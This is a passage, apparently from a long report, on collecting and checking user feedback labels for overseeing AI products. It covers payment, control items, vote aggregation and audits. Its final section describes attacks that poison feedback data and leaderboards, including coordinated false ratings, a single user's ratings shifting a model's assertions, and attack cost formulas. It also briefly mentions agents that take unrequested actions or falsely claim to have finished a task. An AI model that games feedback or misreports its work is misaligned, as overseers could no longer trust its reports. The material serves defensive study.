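This assumes that a quick thumbs-up is worth as much as a commercial label and that the developer passes on the whole price. Paying by time would give people even less. At $7.50 an hour, a rating that takes five seconds earns one cent, and the same person would make about a dollar a year. The developer would also have to verify identities, pay transfer fees and keep tax records, which could easily cost more than the payment.

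Payments would be larger for the few people who contribute a great deal, but they would also attract people who click only for the money. That risk is smaller when a label takes skill. Suppose an accountant spends twenty minutes explaining why an agent has calculated a company's sales tax incorrectly. At $60 an hour, that is $20 of work. If the developer asked for the explanation, it should pay the accountant as it would any consultant, because the accountant was no longer just doing their own job.

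### Bargaining, publication and limits on use

Supporters of "data as labor", among them the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, want users to bargain together, perhaps through something like a union. One user who stops rating answers has no effect on a developer, but ten million who stop together might. Users could strike and keep the service if the product lets them opt out of training. But organizing them is difficult because they don't know one another, and a developer may be able to manage with labels from the users who keep providing them.

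Collective bargaining would not make individual payments much larger, since each user's share would still be ten dollars. But it could win things that are worth more to users as a group, such as shorter data retention or a fund for independent audits.

Publishing the labels would return some of their value to the public without paying individuals. Under the European Citizen Science Association's ten principles, which Riley and Mason-Wilkes reproduce, projects should make their data public where possible, tell participants about the outcomes, and credit them in the results. Arena does something similar by funding outside research on AI evaluation. But a chatbot's labels are hard to separate from private conversations and much less useful without them. Publication also helps companies tune their models to please voters, as critics of Arena have complained.

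The two easier principles would cost a developer little. The developer could tell a tenant who reported a missing cleaning fee that the chatbot now lists such fees, and publish the number of similar faults users had found. Most people who report a fault would probably value that more than a four-cent payment.

### Whether a safety purpose changes what users are owed

A developer could promise to use the labels only for safety and argue that users therefore have no claim to payment. People report gas leaks without asking to be paid, because they and their neighbors are at risk. Similarly, payment seems irrelevant if a user flags a chatbot's dangerous advice about medication and the report protects other patients.

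The argument becomes weaker when the developer profits from the safety work. For example, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's new Alignment Index examines whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. These are all matters of oversight, but a company also wants to know about them before it buys an AI agent, and an agent that does them less is easier to sell. A promise to use labels "only for safety" could therefore cover most of what makes a product better.

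The promise means something only if the developer names uses of the labels that it will give up. The developer could use the labels for testing and for blocking harmful actions, but not for training new abilities. An outside auditor would need to be able to check this, since users can't see what goes into a training run.

When labels serve a safety purpose, the developer also has a duty that it cannot meet by paying users. If someone reports a dangerous dose, the developer owes them a prompt correction, even if it has paid them a few cents. The developer is also responsible for testing its own product before release. If it skips those tests because users will find the faults, it shifts the risk and part of its costs onto them.

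### What happens to paid annotators

Free labels can also take work from people who depend on it. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom* describes data labeling as often low-paid, repetitive and precarious. Some of it is much worse. Mühlhoff cites an estimate of more than 100,000 people who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies, and investigations that found post-traumatic stress among them. Cordite's essay concedes that solving puzzles in bed cannot compare with such conditions. A scheme that moved this kind of work to users would spare some workers this harm, but they would lose the income.

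Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, but so far the paid market has grown along with Arena. The Next Web reports that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to almost $1 billion in April, and that Mercor's passed $1 billion earlier in the year. These figures are company revenue, not wages, and the growth could hide losses among people who do the simplest tasks. Users' votes substitute more closely for general preference ratings than for the specialist grading that Mercor sells.

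Automation may threaten both groups. Galaxy Zoo's team once measured its volunteers' output in "Kevin-weeks", a unit equal to the number of galaxies a doctoral student named Kevin could classify in a week. The team later trained a program called Zoobot on 7.5 million of the volunteers' classifications. Zoobot is 99% accurate compared with experts, so it can do much of the work that Kevin and then the volunteers once did.

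Oversight labels leave more work for paid people, because somebody has to check the users' judgments. The developer of the lease chatbot still needs a reviewer to read a random sample of leases whose tenants never complained. A developer that saves money on routine ratings could spend some of the savings on this review work, and offer the work first to the annotators whose ratings it no longer buys.

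## Checking label quality and combining answers

Suppose three people read the same lease summary, and two of them think it leaves out a charge. The developer needs one label, "faulty" or "fine", and an estimate of how likely that label is to be right. The estimate depends on how often each person is right and on whether the three tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many control items to use

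A developer can measure a person's accuracy directly with control items, whose answers the developer already knows. For example, if careful users judge 90% of summaries correctly and careless ones 60%, the developer could trust anyone who gets at least 80% of the control items right.

| Control items | Correct answers needed | Careful users who pass | Careless users who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
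| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

Separating the two groups well takes about twenty items. Even then the measurement is rough, since someone who gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%.

Short tests work better if they continue during the job. In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), people who labeled pictures of stained tissue first took a five-picture quiz. One picture in every five was then a control item, and contributors had to stay above 60% accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, someone guessing at random gets at least three out of five right half the time, so a quiz alone would not reliably keep guessers out.

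Each control item also uses up an answer that could have gone to a real question. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best number of control items for numerical estimates, such as guesses at prices. If *k* is the number of control items per person and *r* is the number of people answering each real question, the expected squared error is proportional to (1/*r*)(1 + 1/*k*). Going from one control item to ten nearly halves the second factor, from 2 to 1.1, but going from ten to twenty only reduces it to 1.05. The best number of control items is roughly the square root of the total number of questions a person answers, or about ten in a hundred. It is higher if people differ in precision as well as bias, and the theory does not cover yes-or-no labels.

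Someone who rates two answers a week would need a year to rate ten control items, and many careless users would still pass a check of only ten items. So for most users of an AI product, a developer can realistically measure accuracy only for a group, such as everyone who asks about leases.

### Control items can distort the answers

People must not be able to recognize a control item. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice and flag control items if a small pool of them keeps repeating. It also points out that people generally crowdsource questions whose answers are hard to get.

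The problem is worse when a question has no agreed answer. For *SemStyle* (2018), workers judged computer-written picture captions, including how descriptive they were. Workers consistently "failed" some of the control questions, so the researchers revised or removed those and added others on which all three annotators had agreed. These changes are reasonable when the original answer was a mistake. But if the question is a matter of taste, a control question based on unanimous agreement only tests whether a worker shares the usual view, and a worker with good reasons for another view fails.

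The mix of control items also matters, because people who look for something rare tend to miss it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes, look for cancerous "blast" cells. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabeled images, and users learned the right answer after each control item. Users who saw blasts in 20% of their control items individually missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabeled images. Those who saw blasts in half of their control items missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

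Faults in AI output are usually rare, so control items with a natural share of faults may teach users to answer "fine". The developer can include more faults or correct the answers afterwards. Some DiagnosUs users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and Epping and colleagues adjusted these probabilities with the formula

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

where *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. They chose *α* and *β* to fit the control items. A positive *β* raises every probability, which offsets a reluctance to say "blast". Where 20% of the control items showed blasts, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Correcting each person's probabilities and then the group's average reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

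### What a majority adds

If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A majority vote of five people is right 94.2% of the time. Going from one person to three reduces the error rate by 9.6 percentage points, and going from three to five reduces it by only another 4.6.

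A developer can collect fewer answers by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, since a third answer can't change the result when they agree. If each person is right 80% of the time, the first two agree 68% of the time, so this takes 2.32 answers on average instead of three. reCAPTCHA's voting rule saved effort in the same way. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method that predicts whether the next annotator will disagree with the crowd. In simulations, it removed 35% of the repeat answers while barely changing the majority labels. These methods reduce the number of answers needed to find the majority's answer, which may still be wrong.

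When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the formula gives a number below *p*, so a majority is less accurate than one person. Epping and colleagues found this in earlier data from students looking for blasts. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majorities of seven missed even more. Overall accuracy can be high despite many misses. If 2% of lease summaries are faulty, someone who always answers "fine" is right 98% of the time and misses every fault.

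### When people share mistakes

People often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. Let *r* now be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur on the same items. If a single answer has variance *v*, the average of *n* answers has variance *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. With independent people, the variance would be *v* divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

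*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, five people are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, twenty to 4.2 and a hundred to 4.8. As the crowd grows, the equivalent number of independent people approaches 1/*r*, so no crowd is equivalent to more than five. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

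"Worth" here means how steady the crowd's share of votes is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) and *Odds Law* (2026) both explain that this is separate from how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the same correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. In each row below, individuals are right 80% of the time on average and *r* is about 0.2. The third row uses a formula from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

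| How people share mistakes | Errors made by a very large majority |
|---|---|
| Half the questions are easy (98% right) and half are hard (62% right) | 0% |
| On one question in five, everyone copies the same person | 4% |
| A shared influence varies between questions along a bell curve | 8% |
| A quarter of the questions are misleading (49% right) and the rest are easier (90% right) | 25% |

A majority vote among a very large group gives the wrong answer whenever the average person is more likely to be wrong than right. In the last row, the vote is therefore wrong more often than one person alone, who is wrong 20% of the time. For lease summaries, a majority vote would miss faults that fool most readers, such as a false but confident statement that there are no further fees.

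Researchers have measured shared mistakes most precisely in AI models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

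People who learn from the same AI system may also come to share its mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help during training made individuals more accurate, but it led to more shared errors than AI help during diagnosis. In a second experiment, however, AI help with earlier diagnoses reduced the errors people shared when they later worked alone. Users of one chatbot have often read similar explanations, so a developer should measure how far their errors overlap before counting their votes as independent.

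### Weighting people by reliability

A developer that knows how accurate each person is can give better judges more weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the best weights for independent people, which are

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that the person is right. Odds from independent people multiply, so their logarithms add, and the natural logarithm of each person's odds serves as the weight of their answer. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone at 60% gets 0.41, and someone at 50% gets zero. It takes six people at 60% to outvote one at 90%.

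A person who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their answers count in reverse. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, give the example of workers who ticked the junk mail when the instructions were to tick the normal mail. Their answers are very useful once someone notices the mix-up. (Deliberate sabotage is harder to reverse, because an attacker can answer some questions honestly.)

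Suppose a person who is right 90% of the time calls a summary faulty, and two people who are each right 60% of the time call it fine. If half of all summaries are faulty, the odds that this one is faulty are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If only 2% are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 49 and the votes raise them to 4 to 49, a probability of about 8%. In that case, the developer should get another opinion before treating the summary as faulty.

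The weights become unreliable when the developer has few control items to estimate *p* from. Someone who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so their weight is infinite and they outvote everyone. Berend and Kontorovich analyze a safer rule for small samples, which sets the weight to *p* − ½, though it cannot make full use of one outstanding judge. Another common remedy adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, with a weight of 1.79.

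### Estimating reliability without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had in mind patient records, in which doctors can record the same fact differently. A talk by Ipeirotis (2011) summarizes the method as a loop. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority answer to each question, and uses them to estimate each person's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

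Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same ten summaries. They all agree on two. Ana disagrees with the other two on one, Ben on three and Carla on four. If we provisionally treat the majority answers as right, Ana is right on nine out of ten, Ben on seven and Carla on six.

Ana disagreed with Ben and Carla on one summary. Taken by itself, her answer has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and theirs together have odds of (7/3) × (6/4) = 3.5 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 3.5 in Ana's favor, a 72% probability that she is right, so the method overturns the majority answer. It keeps the majority answers on the other nine summaries, with probabilities between 85% and 97%.

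The next step recalculates everyone's accuracy, weighting each answer by its probability of being right. Ana's accuracy falls slightly to 89%, Ben's to 64% and Carla's to 50%, so Carla's answers now have almost no influence. Ten summaries are far too few for reliable estimates, but the calculation is the same for ten thousand.

This example gives each person a single accuracy and assumes that half the summaries are faulty. The full method estimates the base rate, and gives each person a separate error rate for each true answer:

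P(true answer is *k*) ∝ *π*_k × *θ*₁(*k*) × *θ*₂(*k*) × …

Here *π*_k is the share of items whose true answer is *k*, and *θ*₁(*k*) is the chance that the first person would have answered as they did if the true answer were *k*. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* where two of three annotators choose category 1, which applies to 20% of items.

Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

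Category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 1 has a probability of only 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, despite winning the vote.

Separate error rates also help identify people who always give the same answer. Ipeirotis describes a worker who put 99.9% of the websites in category G into the right category, but also put 99.2% of those in category X into G. If most websites belong in G, the worker's overall accuracy is high. But this worker is almost equally likely to answer "G" whether a website belongs in G or X, so that answer has almost no effect in the formula.

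The method's weak point is its assumption, set out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If most users share a misconception, the method will rate them as reliable and the few who know better as unreliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension that allows for difficult items, but it cannot detect a misconception that everyone shares. Mistakes can also spread when users check each other's labels. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this risk in Project Sidewalk, where volunteers mark obstacles for people with disabilities in street images and other volunteers from the same population check the marks.

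Including a few control items, which are questions with known answers, can help keep the method's estimates accurate. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that methods of this kind need very few control items if their assumptions hold. In a simulation where the assumptions were wrong, the best share of control items was nearly half of each person's questions, and the simpler approach of scoring people only on control items did better.

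### Combining votes between two answers

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns Arena's votes into scores, is easier to work with if each competitor has a positive strength *s*:

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

Arena's scale uses the same model, with *s* = 10^(*R*/400). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make every competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If answer A beats B in 40 of 60 votes and B beats C in 40 of 60, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly, because A's expected wins over B are 60 × 4/6 = 40 and B's over C are 60 × 2/3 = 40. The model then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

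That prediction assumes that one scale can describe everyone's votes. If C actually beats A in 40 of 60 votes, every answer has 60 wins and 60 losses. The model then gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, even though each vote was 2 to 1. This can happen when voters judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone. A developer should therefore compare the model's predictions with the actual result for each pair before publishing a single ranking.

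### Rewarding agreement without rewarding a fixed answer

Rewarding people for agreement encourages them to give the answer they expect others to give, as happened in the ESP Game. Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a version that rewards two people for agreeing on a shared item and subtracts the agreement expected from their answers on other items.

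Suppose 10% of summaries are faulty and careful users are right 90% of the time. Two careful users judging the same summary agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each says "fine" 82% of the time, so their answers on two unrelated summaries match with probability 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70.

| Strategy of both users | Agreement on the same summary | Agreement on unrelated summaries | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
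| Judge carefully and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Always say "fine" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reward were for agreement alone, users who always say "fine" would earn 1 and careful users would earn 0.82. Subtracting the rate of agreement on unrelated summaries removes this advantage, because users who always say "fine" agree just as often on those. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that in their model, careful and honest answers form an equilibrium that rewards everyone more than any other.

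That model assumes that people who make no effort can only guess at random, but real users may find an easy clue, such as length. If everyone calls long summaries fine and short ones faulty, they will agree more often on shared summaries than on unrelated ones and earn a reward without checking any charges. The method also needs two people to judge the same item, which rules out most private conversations. It suits a panel of paid or volunteer reviewers better than ordinary chatbot users.

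### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that a question has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a lease summary omits a cleaning fee, but whether the summary should warn tenants about a harsh, legal clause depends partly on what they want from it.

A 60–40 split means different things for questions of fact and questions of preference. Suppose 100 independent people, each right 60% of the time, judge whether a fee is missing, and 60 say yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of yes are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. If 60 out of 100 people want a warning, the 60% only describes what those people want. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same distinction and criticizes research that treats the share of people who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct.

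It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about a label because some of them made an error or because their values differ. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared majority labels from AI models and from people on harmful social media posts about US elections. The two sets of labels matched well on clearly defined categories but less well on subjective ones such as satire. A developer can show people the relevant facts and ask again. If their answers converge, the disagreement was probably due to error. If they remain divided along lines such as age or religion, the disagreement more likely reflects values, though groups can also differ in what they know.

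Averaging answers can produce a result that hardly anyone wants. If half the tenants want two lines and half want two pages, a one-page summary may satisfy neither group. A majority vote can also hide a serious problem for a minority, such as a layout that blind tenants cannot use with a screen reader. Some questions are for one person to decide, regardless of what other people prefer. For example, the programmer who owns a folder should decide whether an agent may delete it.

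For questions of value, the developer should keep the full distribution of labelers' answers and report it by group. If a choice affects only the user who makes it, the developer can leave it to that user. If one rule has to cover everyone, someone accountable should decide the rule openly. Labelers can then judge whether an AI response breaks it, which is much closer to a question with a right answer.

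### Answers that people get from AI

Poor answers were common before chatbots. Oppenlaender and colleagues cite a 2008 study on Mechanical Turk in which almost half the responses were uninformative. Some workers had left them almost empty or pasted in text. Control questions became a standard defense, but later research showed how workers could game them. By 2018, researchers were reporting answers that seemed to come from bots.

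Workers who pass questions to a language model are harder to catch with control items, because the model may answer those items better than a careful person would. Screening with control items could then favor workers who don't do the work themselves. If these workers use the same model that the developer wants to oversee, its mistakes may be recorded as human-approved.

Their answers are also likely to share errors. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among strong AI judges, even an unlimited number of judges provides only as much information as about 1.8 independent votes (1/0.56). A thousand workers who consult similar models could therefore give the developer less information than two people who answer independently.

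By-product labels have some protection against this, since a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. But the programmer may ask a second AI system to review the change and then accept whatever it recommends. The programmer's decision is still real, but it is no longer an independent human check. If the software can detect that an AI review came first, it should record that with the label.

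Software can also look for signs of careless work. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict labeling mistakes from users' behavior and rules based on expert knowledge, and needed as few as 50 expert-checked labels to adapt it. In an experiment with 34 people, warnings from the model increased the precision of their labels by 19.2% without slowing them down. This method helps with careless people, but an AI agent that operates the browser could avoid detection by imitating ordinary behavior. It is safer to ask users about things a model has no access to, such as whether the repair that a tenant discussed with the landlord ever took place.

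### Auditing the labels

To find out whether by-product labels are good enough, a developer has to compare a random sample of them with expert judgments. The sample should include lease summaries that nobody complained about. If summaries that omit charges are rare, a simple random sample will contain very few of them, so it is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged summaries separately. The numbers below are invented.

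| | Flagged by users | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in a month | 300 | 9,700 |
| Summaries the experts read | 200 | 500 |
| Faulty summaries they found | 140 | 10 |
| Estimated faulty summaries in the month | 210 | 194 |

In this example, 70% of the flags are correct, but users catch only 210 of about 404 faulty summaries, or 52%. Ten faults in 500 unflagged summaries could come from a true rate of about 1% to 3.7%, so users could be catching between 37% and 69% of faulty summaries. If that range is too wide to act on, the experts should read more unflagged summaries. An audit of the flags alone would have shown that 70% were correct, but not how many faulty summaries users missed.

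At least two experts should read each lease without seeing the user's label or each other's answer, and a third can settle their disagreements. Experts make mistakes too, as the professional transcribers did when von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA. If the experts often disagree, the developer may have asked a question with no agreed answer.

The developer then repeats the calculation for each topic and each group of users. Tenants may catch most omitted cleaning fees but few omitted penalties for leaving early, because they learn about the penalties only when they move out. Tenants reading in a second language may miss faults that others catch. The developer could keep using the users' labels where they are reliable and pay experts to label the rest.

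The developer should set a minimum sample for every group and topic that matters, because accuracy estimates from small samples are imprecise. Among the expert-checked labels that Li and colleagues used from Chicago, 2,386 concerned curb ramps but only 48 concerned missing sidewalks. If 80% of those 48 labels were right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. To get an overall figure, the developer should then weight the results by how common each group or topic is.

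If ten tenants judge each of 100 summaries, the developer has 1,000 votes but evidence about only 100 summaries. Hossain and colleagues compared a statistical test that treated every vote as independent with one that treated each item as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

The developer needs to repeat the audit when it changes the model or the interface, because users may start to miss different faults. Experts can read a lease only if the tenant allows it, so the results may not hold for people who refuse. With the tenants' permission, the developer can use some of the checked summaries as control items for the next round of reviewers. It should withhold the rest from reviewers, because an audit is of little use if they have already seen the answers.

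## Protecting the labels from hostile participants

A landlords' association could ask its members to use the lease chatbot and give a thumbs-up to every summary that leaves out a fee. Their ratings would agree with one another, so a method that infers reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, might give the members the highest reliability scores.

### Who spoils labels, and how

A careless user clicks without reading. If the clicks are random, they add noise to the labels without favoring either answer, and the developer can largely compensate by collecting more labels. A careless user who always clicks "fine" does more harm, because those clicks hide faults.

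Jokers give false or rude answers for fun. Their answers are often easy to recognize, but there can be many of them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied messages that members of the public sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Some of the rude messages may have come from people who were annoyed rather than joking.

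Members of an organized group agree on a false answer in advance, which defeats majority voting wherever enough of them judge the same item.

An interested party, who gains from a particular result, may answer every other question honestly, so their record looks good. AI companies are the obvious example, since a high place on Arena helps them sell a model. Outsiders can also have money at stake. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* has 378 traders and a modest volume of about $89,000. Interested parties don't always need false votes, since the private testing that Singh and colleagues criticized let companies choose among results from honest voters.

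Automated accounts can add volume to any of these. One prankster with a program can outvote thousands of people, and the resulting labels don't reflect anyone's experience of the product.

### Why reCAPTCHA's designers thought poisoning was infeasible

reCAPTCHA was open to this kind of abuse because its control words came from earlier visitors. If visitors could get a false reading accepted, the system would start testing other people against it. Von Ahn and colleagues considered this danger and called such an attack infeasible. A word needed three matching answers to become a control word, each from a visitor who had passed the test. The system chose control words from more than 100,000, each equally likely to appear, so the chance of guessing three was

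(1/100,000)³ = 1/10¹⁵

The calculation assumes that the attacker guesses, which is reasonable for a program that cannot read the words. But a hostile person can type the control word correctly and type something false for the other word. People passed reCAPTCHA 96.1% of the time, so the control words offered almost no protection against people who had agreed on a false answer. Three of them would all pass about 89% of the time (0.961³).

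Participants could not choose which words they received, and this protected the system. If a group supplies a share *q* of all answers and the system assigns words at random, the chance that the first three answers to a word all come from the group is *q*³. Members of a small group would rarely receive the same word.

### The 2009 *Time* magazine poll

An organized group from the loose collective Anonymous tested this in April 2009, when *Time* was running an online poll to choose the world's most influential person. The group had written programs that voted automatically, and it arranged the candidates so that the first letters of the top 21 names spelled "Marblecake, also the game". *Time* then added reCAPTCHA to the poll. The automated votes stopped, and within a couple of hours the phrase had turned into gibberish, according to Music Machinery's *The Time Empire Strikes Back* (2009).

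According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the group next tried to write software that could read the puzzles, but gave up after a few days. The group also tried and failed to corrupt reCAPTCHA's data by typing the same obscene word for every unknown word, hoping that the system would eventually accept it. About a dozen core members and some helpers then typed the puzzles by hand, a few of them spending more than 40 hours. They restored the phrase, and *Time* published the results with it intact and the founder of the website 4chan in first place.

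Von Ahn told the blog that the group had submitted tens of millions of votes before reCAPTCHA and only about 200,000 afterwards. reCAPTCHA was serving over 400 million puzzles a week, so even if all 200,000 answers had contained the false word, they would have made up 0.05% of a week's total. The chance of a word getting three false answers in a row is then about one in 8 billion. At 2.7 puzzles per word, 400 million puzzles cover roughly 150 million words a week, so the group could expect to corrupt about one word a year.

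Von Ahn also said that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to make any progress. That would have raised its share to 5% and the chance to one in 8,000, producing about 18,500 false control words a week. Because the formula cubes the share, 100 times as many answers would have produced about a million times as many false control words.

Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said that the system also had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A reader replied that "cabbage" would have worked just as well as an obscenity, and Maurer said there were other filters but didn't describe them. He and von Ahn were defending their own system, but the arithmetic supports them.

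The poll had much weaker protection than the book transcriptions. Voters could choose their candidate, so the group could direct all its votes to the candidate it wanted. Chatbot users are in the same position because they choose their requests and which answers to rate. Nobody else might ever rate the same conversation, so these ratings lack the random assignment that protected reCAPTCHA.

### Meta's attempt to tell helpers from trolls

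Ju and colleagues looked for ways to learn from users when some are "trolls" who mislead on purpose or through laziness. They took messages that paid workers had labeled as safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, with about ten messages each. In each test, half the users labeled correctly and the other half were trolls of a single type, such as users who reversed 80% of their labels. The team trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its errors on 1,000 messages with clean labels, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight.

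Most of the defenses begin by splitting the data into parts. A model trained on the other parts predicts the labels in each part, and a label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious. The developer can reverse it, remove it, or remove everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. The most elaborate method gives each example the score

score = *α* × (trust in this label) + (1 − *α*) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

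Trust in a label is the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.3. With *α* at 0.5, the example's score is 0.6 if trust in the user's other labels averages 0.9, but only 0.25 if it averages 0.2. The developer removes examples that score below a threshold, so a doubtful label can be kept if the user's other labels are trusted.

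The table shows the classifier's error rate with each method.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls often label at random | Trolls always say "safe" | Trolls send only subtle unsafe messages and say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 11% | 18% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
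| Blend labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious examples | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Score the example and the user together | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal, for comparison | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that a developer should consider each user's whole record. The table supports this only for methods that also use individual examples. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples in most cases, since even a troll who reverses 80% of their labels gets some right.

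The best method against trolls who reversed labels caught 83% of the examples it should have removed. But only 54% of what it removed belonged in that group, so it also discarded a lot of usable data, which is a serious loss for a product with few ratings.

The last type of troll matters most for oversight. These users seek out harmful messages that look harmless and approve them. Against them, no method did better than having no defense, and most did worse. The researchers suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages, so the model had nothing to compare them with. A developer could have its own experts supply some.

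The team also tried two of the methods on 527 real BlenderBot 3 messages. Scoring the user and the message together identified bad messages better than scoring messages alone. This is weaker evidence about labels, because the methods were tested on spotting bad messages, not false ratings.

The study's setting has dated more than its main idea. Its classifier had 128 million parameters and only sorted messages, whereas developers now use ratings to train models that write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on much larger models that a single user's ratings can change what a feedback-trained model asserts, with little effect on its general test scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated from simulations that about a thousand votes could alter an Arena-style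 leaderboard. The newer defenses still judge people by their whole record.

### Identity checks and rate limits

Huang and colleagues treat defense as a matter of price. In simplified notation, an attack costs

*F* + (*N*/*m*) × *a* + *N* × *c*

where *F* is the cost of preparation, *N* the number of actions needed, *m* the most actions one account can take, *a* the price of an account and *c* the cost of each action. The number of accounts, *N*/*m*, is rounded up. With no defenses, they put the total at about $440, nearly all of it preparation.

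Identity checks raise the price of an account, *a*, and rate limits lower the number of actions each account can take, *m*. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 actions. If accounts cost $1 and allow 1,000 actions each, the attacker needs ten accounts, which cost $10. If the site requires a verified phone number, which raises the price to $5, and allows only 20 actions per account, the attacker needs 500 accounts, which cost $2,500. This would stop most pranksters, but not a company trying to protect a product launch. Huang and colleagues accept that a rich attacker could hire people to vote.

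Most honest users already have an email address or a phone number, so logging in takes them little effort. Rate limits can burden them more. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit from honest users' past activity, for instance at the median. Half of honest users would have been at or above that limit, and the most experienced users may be among them. A CAPTCHA before every vote raises *c*, but it could turn a one-second click into a ten-second task, and software can now pass many CAPTCHAs.

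*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also recommends verified logins, along with limits on how many comparisons a person can view without voting. Such a limit conflicts with Arena's advice that users need not vote when unsure. People who have to vote to continue will sometimes pick an answer at random.

### Anonymity and accountability

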